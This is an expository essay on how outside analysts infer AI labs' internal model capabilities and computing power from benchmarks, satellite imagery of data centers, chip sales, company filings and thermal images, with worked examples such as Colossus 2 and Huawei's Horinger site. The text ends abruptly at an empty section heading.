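# Inferring internally deployed AI capability from external traces

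## What outsiders are trying to estimate, and what they can observe

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model that it built and that outsiders cannot access. The labs that train the strongest models usually work with a new model for weeks or months before selling it, and they never release some models at all. Customers, regulators, competitors and foreign governments therefore have a less current view of the technology than the lab's own staff. Outside analysts estimate this lag from traces: chip purchases, construction, electricity use, published results, product releases, hiring, and the usual delay between training and release.

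*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defined internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) kept that definition and distinguished internal deployment from development, in which a tool exists but does no work yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) used a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or the production of training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The narrow definition suits estimates of what a lab has that nobody else can use, but the wide one is better suited to estimating how fast the lab's research moves, since a public model running on thousands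 of chips without usage limits may help researchers as much as a secret one.

There are few documented cases. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that it finished a speech model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

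### Why the best model stays inside at first

Labs have some ordinary reasons to use models internally that they haven't released. Staff find a model's faults by using it in their own work. Refusal training and content filters take time to build and often reduce capability somewhat, so employees may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Serving a large model is also expensive because each answer ties up many chips, and a lab may own enough chips to serve a few thousand employees long before it can serve hundreds of millions of customers.

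Secrecy is another motive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft. Secrecy also keeps competitors from measuring the model or learning from its answers. Stix and colleagues put most weight on the model's value for research. A lab can use its best model to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive labor, and if that work goes faster, the next model comes sooner. In a race that labs expect to have a single winner, selling access to the model may earn less than keeping it for internal use.

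A lab that delays a model for testing or safeguard work normally releases it once that work is done. Secrecy and research value can become stronger reasons to withhold a model as its capability grows, so a lab might hold back the model that outsiders would most like to know about. A long silence is therefore hard to interpret, because a safety problem, a shortage of chips, or a model too useful to sell could each explain it.

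### What a hidden model gives away

A released system produces evidence whether or not its maker cooperates. Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by independent researchers, press coverage, scrutiny by competitors and market entry itself. They write that internal systems produce no such signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. Laws have narrowed this difference only a little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, but the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and officials cannot independently check them. New York's RAISE Act adds a register of developers, but not of their models. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in the proposed federal law, under which regulators could demand code and model weights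 but would first have to know that there was something to request.

Their contrast holds for the model itself but less well for the company around it, which has to buy chips, rent or build data centers, draw power and hire people, mostly in dealings with other firms. Charnock and colleagues want labs to publish what share of internal computing goes to internally deployed models and how those models score on research tasks. They note that shifts of computing power and staff toward internal use would show how fast a lab is automating its research. An outside analyst tries to infer much the same facts without the lab's help. Labs have a commercial reason to keep such figures private, because competitors could use them to detect a new training run well before release.

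### Three quantities

The question "how far ahead is this lab?" can refer to three things. The first is the capability of the internal frontier, meaning the most capable model the lab has working, released or not. The second is the internal-public gap, which is that model's lead over the lab's best public model. The third is how fast the lab's research is moving. Three invented labs show how a lab can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Their scores are points on a capability index, explained in the next part.

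| | Best public model | Best internal model | Progress per year | Internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 174 | 176 | 24 points | 1 month |
| Lab B | 158 | 168 | 12 points | 10 months |
| Lab C | 160 | 160 | 30 points | none |

The gap in months is 12 × (internal score − public score) ÷ points gained per year. Lab B has by far the largest gap, but its internal model is weaker than the one Lab A sells to the public. Lab C releases everything immediately and has the fastest research of the three.

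Because the gap in points is divided by the yearly rate, the same gap becomes a shorter time when research speeds up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) read gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points off a chart of Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Model 2, and converted them at 29 points a year into about three weeks. At half that rate, the same gaps would be about six weeks.

People use "research speed" for both the rate at which capabilities advance and the rate at which researchers work, so "twice as fast" and "ten times as fast" can both be fair descriptions of the same lab in the same month. The chart came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities have advanced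 about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much more research labor that would take. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to grow by the square of 2 to 3, or a factor of 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the requirement, and Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of around 10, with wide uncertainty.

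### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, condenses many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. A single benchmark soon wears out. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, and it separates only those in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got around this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, joined by an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form:

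expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With an invented slope of 0.2 per point, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 88%. A model 30 points above scores 99.8%, so the test can barely distinguish it from stronger models. Fitting all known results together gives estimates of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (a), which let analysts compare two models that never took the same test. The first version combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

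Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, up from the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Small differences are unreliable. Epoch gives Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier breakdown by Lee, put Astra at 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. For a question about automated research, the software score probably matters more than the overall score.

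The other measure, the time horizon, has more intuitive units. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and showed some capabilities still growing exponentially.

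The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates also become very uncertain when a model nears the top of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon in early 2026 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

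A time horizon measured on tidy tasks also overstates what a model can do in messy work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google at the same success rate, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. ECI scores also overstate performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the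 index.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, dprkay's gap of 1.6 points would correspond to a horizon about 25% longer, a difference many times smaller than an interval like the one for Opus 4.6. Both measures can track a trend over a year, but a three-week lead is too small for the time horizon to detect and close to the limit of what the ECI can detect.

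### From a trace to a belief

An outsider to whom the lab shows nothing cannot test the hidden model. The analyst sees effects of it, and each effect has other possible causes. The likelihood ratio expresses how much an effect is worth as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(trace if the hypothesis is true) / P(trace if it is false)

Multiplying the odds held before by this ratio gives the odds after. Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a lab has a model at least six months ahead of its public one, and the lab then tightens usage limits for paying customers. Heavy internal use could explain that, but so could rising demand or a late delivery of chips. If the analyst would expect the tightening with probability 60% given such a model and 40% without it, the ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 27%. Now suppose that the lab instead publishes a proof that no public model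 can reproduce, with probabilities of 30% and 3%. The ratio is 10 and the chance rises to 71%, although the proof was the less likely of the two events even if the model exists. Its absence would have meant little: 0.70 / 0.97 is 0.72, which lowers the chance from 20% to 15%. (Multiplying ratios for several traces in a row is safe only if the traces are independent given the hypothesis.)

Outsiders looking at the same trace disagree about what sped up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that the scores sped up because Anthropic adopted at scale the training method OpenAI had used a year earlier for reasoning models, which work through a problem at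 length before answering. OpenAI's rate of improvement had similarly doubled when it introduced those models in 2024, and coding agents were then too weak to be the reason.

Both accounts predict the steeper line, so the line alone barely favors either. Records from inside the lab could distinguish between them, but METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders are left with METR's verdict, which is itself a trace. It deserves some weight, partly because, as Mowshowitz points out, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it examined the evidence.

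### Early and late signs

A leading indicator moves before the quantity of interest does, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Chip orders lead because a lab needs the chips before it can train the model. Benchmark scores of released models lag because the lab has already used the model for some time. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress from benchmark scores within two to three months. If public scores arrive three months after the lab has the model, outsiders learn of the change after five or six months, by which time a lab that gains 24 points a year has added 10 to 12 points. Mowshowitz gives a real example in which the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 times, based on public models alone, to about 1.9 times when recent internal models were added.

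Leading indicators avoid the delay, but they show only what a lab could do. A lab that buys a hundred thousand chips may use them all to serve customers. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what is being estimated. A fall in recruitment might come before a jump in capability but after the change in research speed, if managers stop hiring only once AI already does the work.

### Who makes the estimates

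Research groups publish most of the public estimates. Epoch AI, for example, tracks where AI chips end up, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Investors also have a direct interest. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as Cotra notes, and anyone buying the shares has to decide how that affects their value. Regulators need to know which labs and models their rules should cover.

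The stakes are higher for a rival state. A government that believes a foreign lab is a year ahead, when the lead is only a month, may drop safety tests to catch up, try to steal the model, or consider sabotage while there is still time. A government that misses a large lead may leave its networks open to attacks it thinks are impossible, or reject an agreement it would have wanted. A state can also make a mistake by measuring the wrong quantity. If it ranked the three invented labs by internal-public gap, it would focus on Lab B. But after a year at unchanged rates, the lead of Lab A's best model over Lab B's would have grown from 8 points to 20, and Lab C's best model would have overtaken Lab B's too.

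## Estimating a lab's computing power from chips, contracts and buildings

A lab's chips need a building, power and cooling. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has by measuring buildings from above or by tracking spending. Epoch AI does both, with one database that covers AI data centers site by site and two that estimate how many AI chips each maker has sold and which companies own them. Company filings add prices and contract sizes. SpaceX and Anthropic both published detailed filings in 2026 before selling shares to the public.

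### Finding a site and dating it

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centers from news reports, company announcements or older databases, according to its *Methodology*. The New York Times, for example, alerted the group to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 km apart.

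From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling is especially hard to hide. A cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air can't carry away that much heat, so liquid carries it from the cabinet to large outdoor equipment that releases it.

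Analysts compare satellite images over time to date the construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show when a company clears the land and puts on the roofs, but analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less to count fans. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but high-resolution ones arrive only sporadically. As a result, a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts (GW) by the time analysts record that it has passed 1 GW. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a company builds at that pace, a six-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of 1.8.

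Companies' own construction dates can be unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements by Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of its site in Ajman. Khazna reported on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

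Local permits can show what images leave out, such as how many buildings are planned and who owns them. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined output often matches the site's peak power, but it is increasingly lower at the largest AI sites, so relying on generators alone would underestimate those sites' power. What a company builds can also differ from what its permits allow. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 show 35.

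### From cooling equipment to IT power

IT power is the electrical power that a data center's computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overhead. To estimate it, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas follow:

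IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

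Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states how much water the towers handle, 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

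144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists it at 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized the cooling for denser equipment to be added later. The permit confirms how much heat the towers can remove, which is only an upper limit on how much the computers produce.

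### From IT power to chips

Analysts can rarely see what is in the racks. Heim and Pilz objected in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type or number of chips, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Epoch AI gets around this by asking which chips the owner was buying at the time. It assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale, so a Google building that opened in early 2026 should hold a mix of the sixth and seventh generations of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. The formulas are:

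chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that can perform 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second.

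For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a factor of 1.74, so 79 / 1.74 = 45 MW of the 79 MW in an Omaha building reaches the chips. If each chip drew 700 watts, a figure invented for this example, the building would hold about 65,000 chips. Their total computing power depends on the chip generation, as Epoch AI's figures for the five Omaha buildings show.

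| Building | In operation | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 500 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 600 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The last building would have ten times the computing power of the first on the same electricity. Across the industry, computing power per unit of electricity grows more slowly, but the effect is still large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven, and better chips account for most of the difference. Misidentifying the chip generation can therefore cause a larger error in the estimate than miscounting the cooling fans.

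Even an exact chip count can lead to a wrong estimate of computing power. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so confusing the two doubles or halves the estimate. The speeds on Nvidia's data sheets are also usually for a special mode called sparsity, and are twice what most work achieves.

A final model estimates cost from capacity. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, each Omaha building would cost $3.0 billion.

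### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the real cooling capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that about 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 300 MW, that range is 214 to 420 MW.

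Using several sources for one site narrows the range. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI use, Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The percentage error also shrinks when an analyst adds up many sites, provided the errors at different sites are independent. If ten sites are the same size and each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the total has about an 80% chance of being within 11%. Mistakes that affect every site in the same way don't cancel. For example, if a company's newest chips arrived six months late, the analyst would overestimate the computing power of all its recent buildings.

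Estimates can also go wrong when analysts mistake one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers, which use large fans but don't evaporate water. The implausible result exposed the error, but a mistake that only doubled the estimate for a small site might have gone unnoticed.

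### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt claim

In January 2026 Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2, xAI's new data center in Memphis, had become the first AI site to reach 1 GW, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI contradicted this in a January 19 post, reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run that many chips at full power "even in winter conditions", and Epoch AI didn't expect it to reach a gigawatt until May.

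The contradiction would remain even if the cooling model were far off. SpaceX, which has since merged with xAI, later disclosed that the site's first 110,000 chips used about 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 MW. If the true cooling capacity were twice Epoch AI's estimate, the site could still have handled only 700 MW.

SpaceX's filing also provided a check on the images. In September 2025, Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers at the site, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX's figure for the first cluster was 210 MW. Multiplying SpaceX's figure by the overhead of 1.14 gives the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists for January 2026. The entry lists 490 MW for April and 946 MW for mid-June, when the site had 440,000 chips, fewer than Musk had announced five months earlier.

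Whether the site had reached 1 GW by June depends on whether the figure covers only the servers or the whole facility. The servers alone had about 830 MW that month, but total facility power was above 1.1 GW even with the lower of Epoch AI's two standard overheads. Measured by total power, the site passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June, so the January forecast was about right. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had forecast the milestone for February, two to four months too early. Satellite images are less reliable for predicting when a company will finish a site than for showing what it has already built.

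### Chip sales, and what they could establish at Horinger

The second route starts with chip sales. Analysts estimate how many AI chips each maker has sold, convert the number to H100e, and estimate each buyer's share. By late 2025, customers had received chips totaling roughly 15 million H100e. This route has the advantage of counting chips wherever they end up, including in buildings that analysts haven't found.

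The two routes are not fully independent. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its own analysis of xAI's buildings, and its estimate for Amazon partly on the same kind of analysis. When it estimates what a building contains, it therefore uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its building analysis. Citing both databases as agreeing about xAI would count the same evidence twice.

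At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centers, the routes complement each other. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, started from satellite images of three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone the roofs carry very little cooling equipment, so they left it out. The four finished buildings in the other zones have cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the district, which leaves 216 MW, of which 170 MW is in the three buildings already operating. (Moving fans and water vapor gave these away.)

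Cottier and Bye estimated the chips in each building from what Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). This total is plausible, since it would take about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

The sales figures have some outside support. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 1.5 million chips of the two types by the end of March 2026. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 507,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. If the 2025 rate continued into 2026, the two estimates roughly agree, although they may rest on some of the same industry data.

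The Horinger estimate has a wide interval, but it is precise enough for the comparison that Cottier and Bye wanted to make. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or 13% at the top of the interval. Comparing the sites' electrical power would have given 18%, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. A government that relied on power alone would therefore overestimate the site's relative capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

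The study reveals much less about China as a whole. Cottier and Bye found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and there may be more. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, and that the largest tenant files no annual report with US regulators. The paper's own count, over 24 GW, includes data centers unrelated to AI.

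Limits on chip supply help estimate computing power when maps of data centers are incomplete. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Huawei has little of it. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That output limits how many Huawei chips undiscovered buildings could hold, but it doesn't limit the chips that Chinese companies get from other makers.

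### Spending, rental contracts and company filings

If a company builds its own data centers, an analyst can estimate their power capacity by dividing the company's capital spending by the cost per gigawatt. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $19 billion pays for about 500 MW. This gives only a rough idea of when the capacity became available, because a company may repay construction loans years after a site opens.

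Capital spending can't be used to estimate the computing power of a lab that rents. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). That is enough for about 13 MW, but by the end of June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

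Dividing a rental contract's annual price by the market price per megawatt gives an estimate of the power rented. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, puts recent deals for Nvidia's newest chips at about $16 million per megawatt per year. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at SpaceX's two Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* summarizes the deal as about 300 MW and 220,000 chips. At 22V's price, $15 billion a year should buy about 940 MW, three times the reported power.

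Part of the difference is probably a premium for speed and flexibility. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic has said short-term computing power costs it "significantly more" than long-term contracts, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports. The payments may also cover capacity at Colossus 2 beyond the 300 MW. Either way, an estimate based only on the price would have been off by more than the largest error Epoch AI expects from its cooling model.

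Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, made far more of its commitments public, but published totals vary widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. After two amendments, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the total at $900.9 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that such totals measure different things. The June figures include $321.4 billion of leases and $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, and Anthropic signed or amended agreements worth about another $245 billion after that date. It also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which it leaves out of its table of commitments. Some of these figures overlap, so they can't be meaningfully added together.

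These commitments also differ in how firm they are. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, found that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Another $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or belongs to contracts that one side can end. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

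For an estimate of what Anthropic has now, its quarterly expense is more useful than any of these totals. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $39.5 billion at a yearly rate. At $16 million per megawatt, that would pay for 2.5 GW. But $5.0 billion of it went to short-term capacity. If that cost as much as the SpaceX deal appears to, at $50 million per megawatt per year, the total falls to about 1.6 GW:

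($20.0 billion / $50 million) + ($19.5 billion / $16 million) = 400 MW + 1,220 MW

Both prices come from deals for Nvidia chips, but Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, which may rent for less. The calculation therefore only roughly estimates the power, and getting H100e from it requires knowing the mix of chips.

The filing is a better leading indicator. Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a large new contract points to capacity more than a year away. Some contracts specify capacity in units of power. For example, an announcement on the website of the Singaporean investor GIC lists agreements for up to 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. The type of chip may stay undecided for longer, because Anthropic's strategy is to commit to buildings first and to most of the chips later.

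Details missing from one company's accounts may appear in those of its suppliers or customers. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a buyer it names only as Customer B. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term computing power for the same quarter without naming the seller. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic, and the near-identical amounts support this. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* used a similar approach for xAI's power supply. Solaris, a listed company that rents out gas turbines, had about 400 MW of turbines serving xAI, with another large block on order for xAI.

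### Capacity that neither route can assign to a lab

Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. In November 2025, the database had 13 sites and covered about 15%.

A simple correction for the missing sites gives a wide range of estimates. Suppose a lab's known data centers add up to 1 million H100e. Dividing by 46% gives 2.2 million, and the ends of the interval give 1.3 and 3.3 million. This calculation also assumes that Epoch AI finds the same share of every company's capacity, which is unlikely. Sites under 100 MW attract little attention, and many of them together could hold a significant share of AI chips. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans but can contain tens of thousands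 of its Trainium chips, so a lab that relies on Amazon will look smaller than it is. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips use more power in the same space.

Chip sales data cover the missing buildings but identify only the chips' owner, who may not be the user. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but since May 2026 Anthropic has rented all of it, about 276,000 H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A satellite image from June would not show which company's models were running there, and an analyst who went by ownership would have credited the whole site to the wrong lab.

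A lab's computing power is even harder to estimate when it shares a site. Anthropic and SpaceX's own AI teams both use Colossus 2, and the split of its 1.1 million H100e between them is not public. If Anthropic's share is between a tenth and a half, it has between 110,000 and 560,000 H100e there. That range is wider than any error in counting the chips, and better satellite images will not narrow it. Inferring much about a hidden model from computing power also requires knowing how the lab divides its share between training, research and customers.

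## What electricity use and heat reveal about activity inside a data center

A finished building full of chips can look the same from above whether it is running at full power or still waiting for a grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists notes that ordinary satellite images show a site's cooling fans but not how fast they turn. Heat and electricity use are better evidence of activity. Nearly all the power a computer draws turns into heat, and the amount it draws varies from second to second in ways that depend on the work it is doing.

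### Hot turbines in Memphis

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which hotter surfaces emit more strongly, so the exhaust of a running gas turbine stands out from that of an idle one. In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 of its 35 turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reports that local officials claimed only 15 were operating. The law center, which opposed the turbines, commissioned a flight with a thermal camera in April, and the images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.

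Willison (2025) attributes the claim about 15 active turbines to the mayor of Memphis. xAI had requested permits for 15 turbines, but that doesn't establish that only 15 were running. Willison also quotes a webinar speaker who argued that the 35 turbines didn't need permits because the rules exempt temporary sources for up to 364 days.

The survey showed that the turbines were on, but not how much power they produced, because a turbine at half load is also hot. The local utility was supplying another 150 MW at about that time. If each turbine produced 10 MW, a figure invented for this example, the site would have had 300 MW with 15 turbines running and 480 MW with 33. An analyst who believed the officials would have underestimated the site's power supply by more than a third.

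Drones can do the same job. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* covers thermal drone footage of xAI's newer turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, and DroneXL (2026) reports that thermal images from late January 2026 showed at least 15 of them running. But few data centers generate their own power. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas found about 2 GW of on-site generation operating at US data centers in mid-2026, three quarters of it at xAI. Developers plan to build about 90 GW, so the method may become more useful.

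For sites on the grid, the analyst would have to measure heat from the data halls, chillers and substations. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this as future research and points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, whose images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters. Images at that resolution could probably show whether a building is in use. Estimating its power use in megawatts is harder, because the heat a chiller removes depends on how much air its fans move as well as on its temperature.

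### The Urals photograph

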